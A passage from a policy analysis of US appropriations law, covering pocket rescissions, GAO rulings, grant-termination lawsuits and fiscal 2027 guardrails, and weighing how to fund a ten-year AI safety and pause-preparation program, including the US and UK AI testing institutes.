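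GAO replied within four days in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (decision B-338788). It pointed out that the act requires the president to make the money available unless Congress passes a bill cancelling it. Under the White House's reading, the money is lost unless Congress acts to save it. GAO concluded that the president could not withhold the money past the end of fiscal 2026.

The housing groups argue that, if the White House's reading is right, a president could send a proposal one minute before midnight on 30 September and cancel whatever money was left. They compare this to the Line Item Veto Act, which let presidents cancel individual items in spending laws until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1998. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, called pocket rescissions "almost the same thing", according to Roll Call's *Appropriators seek ways to curb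 Trump’s spending cancellations* (2026).

The text seems to support GAO's position. It is hard to see why Congress would create a 45-day review and then let a president skip it by sending the proposal late. Budget experts disagree, however, and GAO acknowledges in *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?* that its position has evolved since the 1970s.

There is also a policy argument for cancelling the money, whatever the law allows. The administration said that it no longer needed the refugee funds because illegal border crossings had fallen sharply. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican appropriator, said that Congress should be cutting wasteful spending but wasn't, and that he was glad budget director Russell Vought was. If needs had changed, though, the administration could have made that case to Congress months earlier. CREW's *Three things you need to know about Trump’s “pocket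 rescission” proposal* (2026), from a watchdog group opposed to the move, notes that the president also cited conflicts with his executive orders and budget priorities.

GAO's decision did not release any money. Vought dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan", and the White House does not consider itself bound by an agency of Congress. GAO can sue under the 1974 act to force a release. It did so in 1975 over housing money and dropped the case after the Ford administration released the funds.

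### The lawsuits over the 2026 package

The housing groups sued on 29 September, one day before their money expired. Late the next day, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). Cobb was reluctant either to order the government to commit nearly $60 million before hearing its case or to let the groups lose the money while they waited. The government objected that a court cannot override a deadline set by Congress (Miller, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*).

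Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) describes two more suits filed on 30 September. A coalition of states, including California, Michigan and Maine, sued in California, and an association of organizations that run the migrant education programs sued in Washington. Cobb's order kept the housing money available without deciding whether the pocket rescission was legal. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reported that, as of 7 October, no court had upheld a pocket rescission on the merits.

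It is unclear how far the Supreme Court's order in the foreign aid case applies to these suits. The Court's concern about foreign affairs has little bearing on domestic programs such as housing counseling in Chicago. But its other reason, that the 1974 act may not allow private groups to sue, could apply to any program. The center answers that the act expressly leaves unaffected the claims of "any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". It also argues that the administration can't have wanted a dialogue with Congress, because it sent its proposal while the House was away.

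Research applicants that have not yet won grants may also struggle to prove that they would have received any money, and they would have only a few days to find lawyers and file suit.

### Cancelling grants after an agency has signed them

A pocket rescission reaches only uncommitted money. To stop money that an agency has already committed, the executive branch can terminate the grant.

NIH withheld money on a large scale in 2025. GAO found that it had broken the 1974 act, in a decision covering more than 1,800 cancelled grants and an $8 billion shortfall in new commitments, according to Particle.news' *GAO Finds Trump Administration Broke Law by Withholding $8 Billion*. NIH later closed the shortfall, committing its full grant budget by the end of September. This did not help the laboratories whose grants it had cancelled, since NIH could give the money to other researchers.

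Researchers and states sued. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that NIH did not have to keep paying the disputed grants while the case continued. The majority thought claims for the grant money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a project, so a laboratory could win there and still have lost its staff and experiments.

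Such cases are also slow. The government began ending foreign aid grants and contracts in bulk in early 2025. In September 2026, a judge was still deciding which claims against those terminations could proceed, dismissing three and keeping 15, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid*.

The Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund tested how far commitment can protect money. Before the 2024 election, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not only signed the fund's grants but also arranged for Citibank to hold $20 billion for the recipients. In February 2025 the FBI recommended that the bank freeze the accounts, and it did. EPA terminated the grants the next month. The recipients then spent the year in court:

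- In April 2025, a district judge ordered the government to stop blocking the money, but an appeals court put the order on hold.
- In September 2025, a panel of three appeals judges sided with EPA, 2 to 1, and concluded that the dispute was essentially about contracts.
- In December 2025, the full appeals court threw out the panel's decision and agreed to hear the case again.

Congress recovered almost nothing when it repealed this fund, because EPA had already committed nearly all of the money. But the recipients still could not use it. As with Natcast, the executive branch undid an agreement designed to outlast the administration that signed it, or at least stalled it long enough to do much of the same damage.

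### How slow release affected NIH

NIH had about 31 percent of its fiscal 2026 budget left to commit on 7 August 2026. It committed all of that money by 30 September, in the last 15 percent of the fiscal year.

Congress caused part of the delay by settling NIH's budget four months late. The deadline probably helped to end the delay. As September approached, the administration had to let NIH commit the money, openly propose cancelling it, or let it lapse and answer to senators from both parties who support medical research. With no-year money, the administration could have avoided this choice by carrying the 31 percent into the next year without announcing anything.

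The deadline protected NIH's total funding but not the timing of its awards. An award in September does little to help a laboratory that needed a renewal in February, and an agency rushing to meet the deadline is more likely to fund grants up front.

### Emergency money that the president does not confirm

A president can also withhold emergency money by not confirming Congress's emergency designation, which is usually required before agencies can use the money. The full-year stopgap for fiscal 2025 included the usual rule that no emergency money would become available until the president had designated all of it.

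On 24 March 2025, Trump designated only some of the money, and agencies began spending the amounts he had designated. GAO reviewed three of these agencies and concluded in November 2026 (B-337988, *Application of the Antideficiency Act*) that the partial designation had made none of the money available, and that the Justice Department, HUD and NASA had therefore broken the Antideficiency Act by spending it.

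The favored programs were funded and the rejected ones were not, although the rule was supposed to prevent selective withholding. GAO's decision came almost 20 months later, after the fiscal year had ended. The decision also doesn't help the rejected programs. If the government had followed it exactly, the approved programs would have lost their money too.

A cap-exempt research program that used this kind of designation would need the president's agreement every year. Congress wrote the Cures Act's exemption directly into law, so it did not require a separate designation by the president.

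### Did longer-lasting money fare better?

The cases from 2025 and 2026 do not favor longer periods of availability as clearly as one might expect:

| Money | How long the agency had to commit it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NIH research, fiscal 2025 and 2026 | One year | NIH committed it late, but in full |
| Housing counseling, fiscal 2025 | Two years | OMB withheld $56.1 million of $57.5 million, and a judge suspended the deadline |
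| Refugee assistance, fiscal 2024 | Three years | OMB withheld $567.4 million in the final week |
| CHIPS research | No limit | All of it arrived, but the Commerce Department redirected most of it |

NIH had the shortest deadline and kept its full funding, while programs with two or three years to spend their money lost funding. The administration chose programs for refugees, minority businesses and housing groups because it objected to them, and NIH has far more support in both parties, so the difference doesn't mean that one-year money is safer. If Congress had given the refugee program one-year money, the White House could have used a pocket rescission on it sooner.

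A fair test would compare similar programs that differed only in their deadlines, but such comparisons are rarely possible. These cases suggest at most that a longer deadline helps with late budgets and slow reviews but does little against an administration determined to stop the program.

### What Congress could change in the fiscal 2027 bills

Congress tried some limited protections for fiscal 2026. It set deadlines for agencies to send out grants in a few programs, required some agencies to disclose terminations, and told others to keep enough staff to do their work. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) found that these rules sometimes helped the programs they named but left the others unprotected. Agencies often ignored instructions that appeared only in committee reports or had no means of enforcement. The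 center opposes much of the administration's agenda, but the September 2026 package fits the center's description fairly well.

The simplest addition would be a deadline for releasing the money. Congress could require OMB to release a program's money by, say, 1 March and the agency to award it by 31 July. Any violation would then be obvious while there was still time to sue. The rule would be especially useful for no-year money, because it would add a deadline without making the money expire. It would need some flexibility, because an agency that had to commit every dollar by July might fund weak proposals, much as agencies do in the September rush.

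Congress could also automatically extend the availability of any money that OMB withholds near its expiry date. If the housing money had stayed available for another year, the September proposal would have become an ordinary request, and HUD would have got the money back after 45 days unless Congress agreed to cancel it. The extension would remove the main advantage of a pocket rescission, even if nobody sued in time. But it would also make expiring money more like no-year money, which OMB can still release slowly, so it would work best with a deadline for releasing the money.

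Neither rule would achieve much if nobody could enforce it. The Supreme Court's 2025 order leaves it uncertain whether recipients can sue over withheld money, so Congress could pass a law that lets them sue and specifies which court hears the case. It could also let that court restore a terminated grant instead of only awarding money later. The center argues that clear wording would help recipients in court even if the administration ignored it at first. A lawsuit can still take longer than a laboratory can survive without funding, and judges may hesitate, as Cobb did, to order payments before hearing the whole case.

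Collins said in September that senators were "already looking at language" on pocket rescissions for the fiscal 2027 bills. Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, was doubtful because Republicans had blocked similar language before. Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, wanted to look beyond the annual bills and reconsider the 1974 act. Amending the act would suit a ten-year program better, since a rule in an annual spending act may need renewing every year.

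Any such change needs either the signature of the president whose power it would limit or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Supporters' best chance is probably to attach it to a spending bill that the president wants. Most of the fiscal 2027 spending bills were unfinished in early December 2026, so supporters could still do this, but Collins, who had led the Republican side of the effort, was about to leave Congress.

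## What would a decade of AI preparation work need from its budget?

Rules against withholding money won't do much for AI preparation work until its budget is larger. The main US government office that tests advanced AI systems could spend up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. The housing counseling program stood to lose more than five times that much in the pocket rescission of September 2026.

### What pause proposals want done

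Proposals to pause or slow AI differ widely in how long they would last. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, proposed that governments prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban with no end date, to last until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely.

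A six-month pause could fit within one annual appropriation, while a 20-year pause would need 20. A ban that lasts until scientists agree could need any number, and its length would depend partly on the budget, because scientists are unlikely to agree without evidence from funded research.

The work itself is more consistent than the timetables. A long pause would have to pay for roughly five things:

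- alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend
- evaluation and monitoring, to find out what systems can do and how they behave in use
- security, to keep thieves and hostile governments from copying the most capable models
- verification, to check that companies and other countries are keeping to the pause
- institutions, such as regulators and auditors, that can keep all this going for years

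The 2023 letter covers much of this list. It called for shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit, new regulators for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". It did not specify an amount or how Congress should provide the money.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), an article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, comes closer to a budget, although it does not propose a pause. It recommends that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That formula would work badly in a pause, because if companies responded to the restrictions by cutting their AI research, the minimum for safety would fall just when safety work was supposed to grow.

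### The American testing center

The US testing office belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department agency that also runs the CHIPS research programs. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

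The center's funding has little basis in law. The text of the fiscal 2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST's research account $1.249 billion "to remain available until expended", in a paragraph that does not mention the center. The center's money appears only in the explanatory statement that the Senate Appropriations Committee published to accompany the act. The statement gives NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, and lets it spend "up to" $10 million through the center. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could give the center half as much and still follow the instruction.

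Congress protected other money in the same account much better. The act sets aside $405.3 million for local projects, which the explanatory statement lists, and forbids NIST to transfer that money. A budget presentation by NIST (2026) shows funding for these local projects rising from $222.8 million in fiscal 2024, while funding for the agency's own laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The AI center must compete for the laboratory money.

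Several larger amounts are under discussion:

| Document | Amount for the center | Does it provide money? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory statement, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Yes, from NIST's no-year research account |
| House committee report, fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million | Only if Congress enacts the bill and keeps this amount |
| House authorization bill, June 2026 | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | No |
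| Amendment to that bill, withdrawn | $100 million a year | No |

Along with the extra $5 million in its fiscal 2027 report, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) would require NIST to run a grant program, funded from the $15 million, on AI chip security and ways to verify where the chips are. Countries might one day use such technology to check one another's compliance with a pause. But NIST probably can't start the program under a stopgap.

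The House Science Committee approved the authorization bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered the $100 million amendment, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". The bill text published by the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study that could recommend an amount and consider making the center a separate agency within the Commerce Department, though the Secretary of Commerce apparently would not have to carry it out.

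If the sponsor of the center's own bill can't say what it should cost next year, a ten-year figure will be mostly guesswork.

### Britain's four-year plan

The UK's AI Security Institute has a larger budget than the American center, and its budget covers more years. Britain's science and technology department plans to give the institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all (DSIT, 2025). ABC News reported that the American center gets about an eighth of the institute's annual budget.

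The £60 million is slightly less than the £66 million planned for 2025/26, and DSIT describes it as enough "to maintain current operations". If prices rise by 3 percent a year, the institute's budget in 2029/30 will buy about 19 percent less than its 2025/26 budget did. The plan gives the institute stable funding, but not enough to expand as the systems it tests become more capable.

The plan came out of the government's 2025 spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. CaSE's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) describes it as the first multi-year research budget since 2022. CaSE, which campaigns for British science, welcomed the greater security and ability to plan. But DSIT says its figures are only a guide. It can move money between years, reallocate unspent program money, and reduce funding for work that is not producing the expected results.

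Britain's Labour Party promised ten-year budgets for important research institutions before it won the 2024 election. Ministers decide such budgets, and Parliament still votes on departments' money every year. That vote is less of a threat than in Washington because a British government normally controls the House of Commons. The bigger risk is that the government changes its mind or voters replace it. A new government can hold a new spending review and change the budgets for later years without repealing any law.

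So neither country is legally committed to funding this work for a decade. Britain's plan is more useful to someone deciding whether to take a job, since it at least includes an amount for each of the next few years.

### Salaries and computing power

A ten-year program would probably need to protect its staff first. People who can evaluate advanced AI systems can usually find better-paid work at the companies that build them, so the government has to offer something else, and it will struggle to recruit them for jobs that might disappear partway through the year. There is evidence from medical research that even a short gap in funding drives out junior staff. Congress would need to protect the program's own salaries as well as its grants to avoid furloughs like those of VA's benefits staff.

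The House authorization bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center could employ, regardless of its budget. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew that one too, because nobody yet knew the right number.

Computing power needs a different kind of budget from salaries, which stay much the same from year to year, because a large computer may require one very big payment. Under DSIT's plan, the budget of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, rises from £327 million in 2026/27 to £456 million in 2027/28, when a payment for a new supercomputer comes due, then drops to £337 million the year after.

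A US agency generally can't sign a contract for a purchase until it has the money to cover it. Suppose an AI program with $1 billion a year wants to buy $1.5 billion worth of computing equipment. It can't do this with one-year money unless Congress provides more that year or the program splits the purchase into parts that are useful by themselves. With no-year money, it could save $500 million a year for three years, but Congress often cancels unspent balances like these.

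Buying everything at the start would avoid that risk, but the program would be using very old chips by year ten. Renting is more flexible and spreads the cost, but it makes the program dependent on cloud companies, some of which build the AI systems it is supposed to examine.

Researchers outside government would need computing power too. In June, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. It began as a pilot in 2024 and gives academic researchers and students access to computing power and data. Obernolte said the bill was meant to keep advanced research from happening only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Like the bill for the testing center, it would write a program into law but would still need an appropriation to fund it.

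### Room to change direction

A federal budget takes about 18 months to prepare, a very long time in AI. The explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 pointed NIST toward evaluations of American, Chinese and other foreign models. About four months later, in its report for fiscal 2027, the House committee asked for work on AI agents, open-source models and the location of chips. Any list of research topics that Congress wrote into law in 2027 would probably look dated by 2030 and might be useless by 2037.

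This is a good reason to give the program one lump sum and let its director decide how to use it. But directors and the people who appoint them also change. The CHIPS Act gave the Secretary of Commerce this kind of freedom, and Natcast lost its money when a new Secretary took over.

A current dispute over the National Science Foundation raises the same issue. The president's fiscal 2027 budget would cut the agency by 55 percent, to about $3.96 billion, and concentrate the remaining money on AI, quantum technology and another administration priority. It would also abolish the directorate that funds social science. Both chambers' bills reject a cut that deep, but they treat the directorate differently, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. In its report, the Senate committee explicitly refuses to close the directorate.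 The House version doesn't address the closure and leaves the agency more discretion. AI research would gain from the president's plan, so its supporters might worry less about executive discretion, but a later president could use the same discretion to move the money out of AI safety.

Congress could compromise by setting minimum shares. For example, it could require a $1 billion-a-year program to spend at least 15 percent on each of the five kinds of work listed above. That would commit $750 million a year and leave $250 million for whatever turned out to matter most. The director could go below a minimum only after notifying the Appropriations Committees, a process called reprogramming. The fiscal 2026 act already applies a similar check to the patent office, which has to submit a spending plan and follow the reprogramming procedures before it can use any fees above the amount Congress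 expected.

Minimum shares would stop a president from abolishing verification research, but they would do less to prevent changes within a category. "Evaluation", for example, could mean searching for dangerous behavior, or it could mean helping American companies show that their products beat Chinese ones. Both are legitimate government work, but only the first prepares for lifting a pause. If Congress defined the term narrowly enough to settle the question, it might rule out some test that nobody had thought of yet.

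### Independence from the White House and from AI companies

A testing center is only useful in a pause if people believe its results. The public has to trust that a new system was found safe enough to release without influence from the company that built it, and the company has to believe that a finding against release wasn't political.

A long period of availability does little for this, as the American center shows. Its money comes from a no-year account, but its new director was fired in April 2026, within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing the job since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White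 House office.

Some critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps a larger budget. Both could be right, but a larger budget would not make up for findings that nobody trusts.

Companies can influence the center in other ways. Testing has depended on developers voluntarily sharing information about their models, so the center has a reason to stay on good terms with them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. That is welcome, but it would be awkward for the center to depend on lobbying by a company whose systems it tests.

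Britain's institute isn't independent of ministers either. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, it is a directorate of DSIT, and its £240 million is part of a £2 billion plan to expand the use and development of AI in Britain. The same department therefore promotes AI and funds the institute that warns about its risks. Giving the testers their own board and a director with a fixed term would probably protect their independence more than a few extra years of funding, though neither would be much use without a budget.

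### A billion dollars a year for ten years

Suppose Congress decides to spend $1 billion a year on AI preparation work from 1 October 2027 to 30 September 2037. That is a hundred times what the testing center could spend in fiscal 2026, so it is an ambitious figure, chosen mainly because it is easy to work with. By the end of September 2030 the program has run for three years, and a new Congress that dislikes it is about to be elected. How much the program has left depends on how the first Congress provided the money:

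| Design | Committed after three years | Enacted but not committed | Ten-year total if Congress passes nothing more | Ten-year total if Congress cancels everything uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Ten yearly installments, all enacted at the start | $3 billion | $7 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| $10 billion no-year fund, committed at $1 billion a year | $3 billion | $7 billion | $10 billion | $3 billion |
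| $10 billion no-year fund, committed at $2 billion a year | $6 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Schedule exempt from spending caps, with yearly votes | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion | $3 billion |

If Congress is merely deadlocked or distracted, the three designs that enact all the money at the start deliver $10 billion, while annual appropriations and the cap-exempt schedule stop at $3 billion. The exemption might make the yearly votes easier to win, as it seems to have done for the Cures Act, but it doesn't guarantee any money without them.

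If Congress is hostile and has the votes, most of the difference disappears. The installments and the slower no-year fund end up with the same $3 billion as annual funding. Only the program that committed its money quickly ends up with more, and the agency could still cancel some of that program's grants and contracts.

The installments and the slower no-year fund look identical in the table but would work differently. An agency can't commit an installment before the year it becomes available, so it can't respond to a threat by signing contracts early, and a big computer purchase has to wait. An agency with the whole $10 billion can sign early and buy the computer without waiting. However, the full $10 billion would count against the first year's spending limit unless Congress exempted it. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill for commerce, justice and science has $81.06 billion in regular discretionary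 money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A $1 billion installment would take about 1.2 percent of a bill that size, while the whole fund would take more than 12 percent.

Committing $2 billion a year also has a drawback: the program would have to choose some of its research about four years in advance. The fund would run out after five years, so each year's awards would have to cover two years of work for the program to last ten. Awards signed in the first year would pay for years one and two, and those signed in the fifth would pay for years nine and ten. The program could reduce this problem by funding good people and laboratories for long periods and letting them change topics, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, but the government would then have less control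 over what research it funds.

A real program would also start slowly, because there are not enough trained people to absorb $1 billion in the first year. If the agency with the no-year fund commits $200 million in year one, $500 million in year two and $1 billion in year three, it will have $8.3 billion uncommitted when the hostile Congress arrives. With one-year appropriations, the $1.3 billion it had not committed over those three years would already have expired. Starting slowly is probably the sensible way to run the program, but it leaves more of the fund exposed to that Congress.

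None of these designs adjusts for inflation. At 3 percent a year, a flat $1 billion in year ten buys about as much as $766 million would in year one:

$1 billion ÷ 1.03⁹ ≈ $0.766 billion

Over the decade, the $10 billion buys only about $8.8 billion of work at first-year prices. Keeping the budget level in real terms would take about $11.5 billion, with annual funding rising to roughly $1.3 billion in the final year. Having all the money on the first day doesn't make up the shortfall, because an ordinary appropriation earns no interest while it is in the Treasury.

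The 3 percent is also an average. Computing power has tended to get cheaper, while salaries for AI researchers could rise much faster than overall prices. A program that spent mostly on people might lose more than a quarter of its capacity by year ten, even if its budget were never cut.

### The case against strong protection

There are some good reasons to hesitate before locking this money in as firmly as possible. Several of them should appeal even to people who worry about advanced AI and so naturally want it locked in.

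The most obvious risk of guaranteed money is that the plan may be wrong. Congress had to correct Project BioShield's focus on finished products partway through, and AI preparation work would start with even less knowledge of what works. If the line of alignment research that looked most promising in 2028 turned out to be a dead end, the managers of a program with guaranteed money would have less reason to admit it, and their grantees would have good reason not to.

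Strong protection would also weaken Congress's leverage over whoever runs the program, so it helps only if those people remain trustworthy. Suppose Congress had given the US testing center a secure ten-year budget in early 2026. The center would now have plenty of money but still no permanent leader, and it still wouldn't be publishing its results. Members of Congress who wanted it to resume publishing would have lost one of their best ways to make that happen, the threat to withhold next year's money.

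Annual funding did not prevent any of the center's problems. But the amount at stake was $10 million, and Congress can still change the terms in the next bill.

A program can also keep its funding after the need for it has ended. A pause might end in year four because researchers had answered the main safety questions, or because other countries had refused to join and the effort had collapsed. An agency with six more years of money would be tempted to find something else to do. Congress could require the program to return its uncommitted money within, say, a year of the pause ending, but then the staff who advise on when it is safe to end the pause would have a financial interest in prolonging it. An administration that wanted the money back could also get it by lifting the restrictions early.

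Guaranteeing the money whether or not the pause continues would remove both incentives. Some money would be wasted if the pause ended early, though perhaps not much, since governments would presumably still want to test AI systems after companies resumed building more powerful ones.
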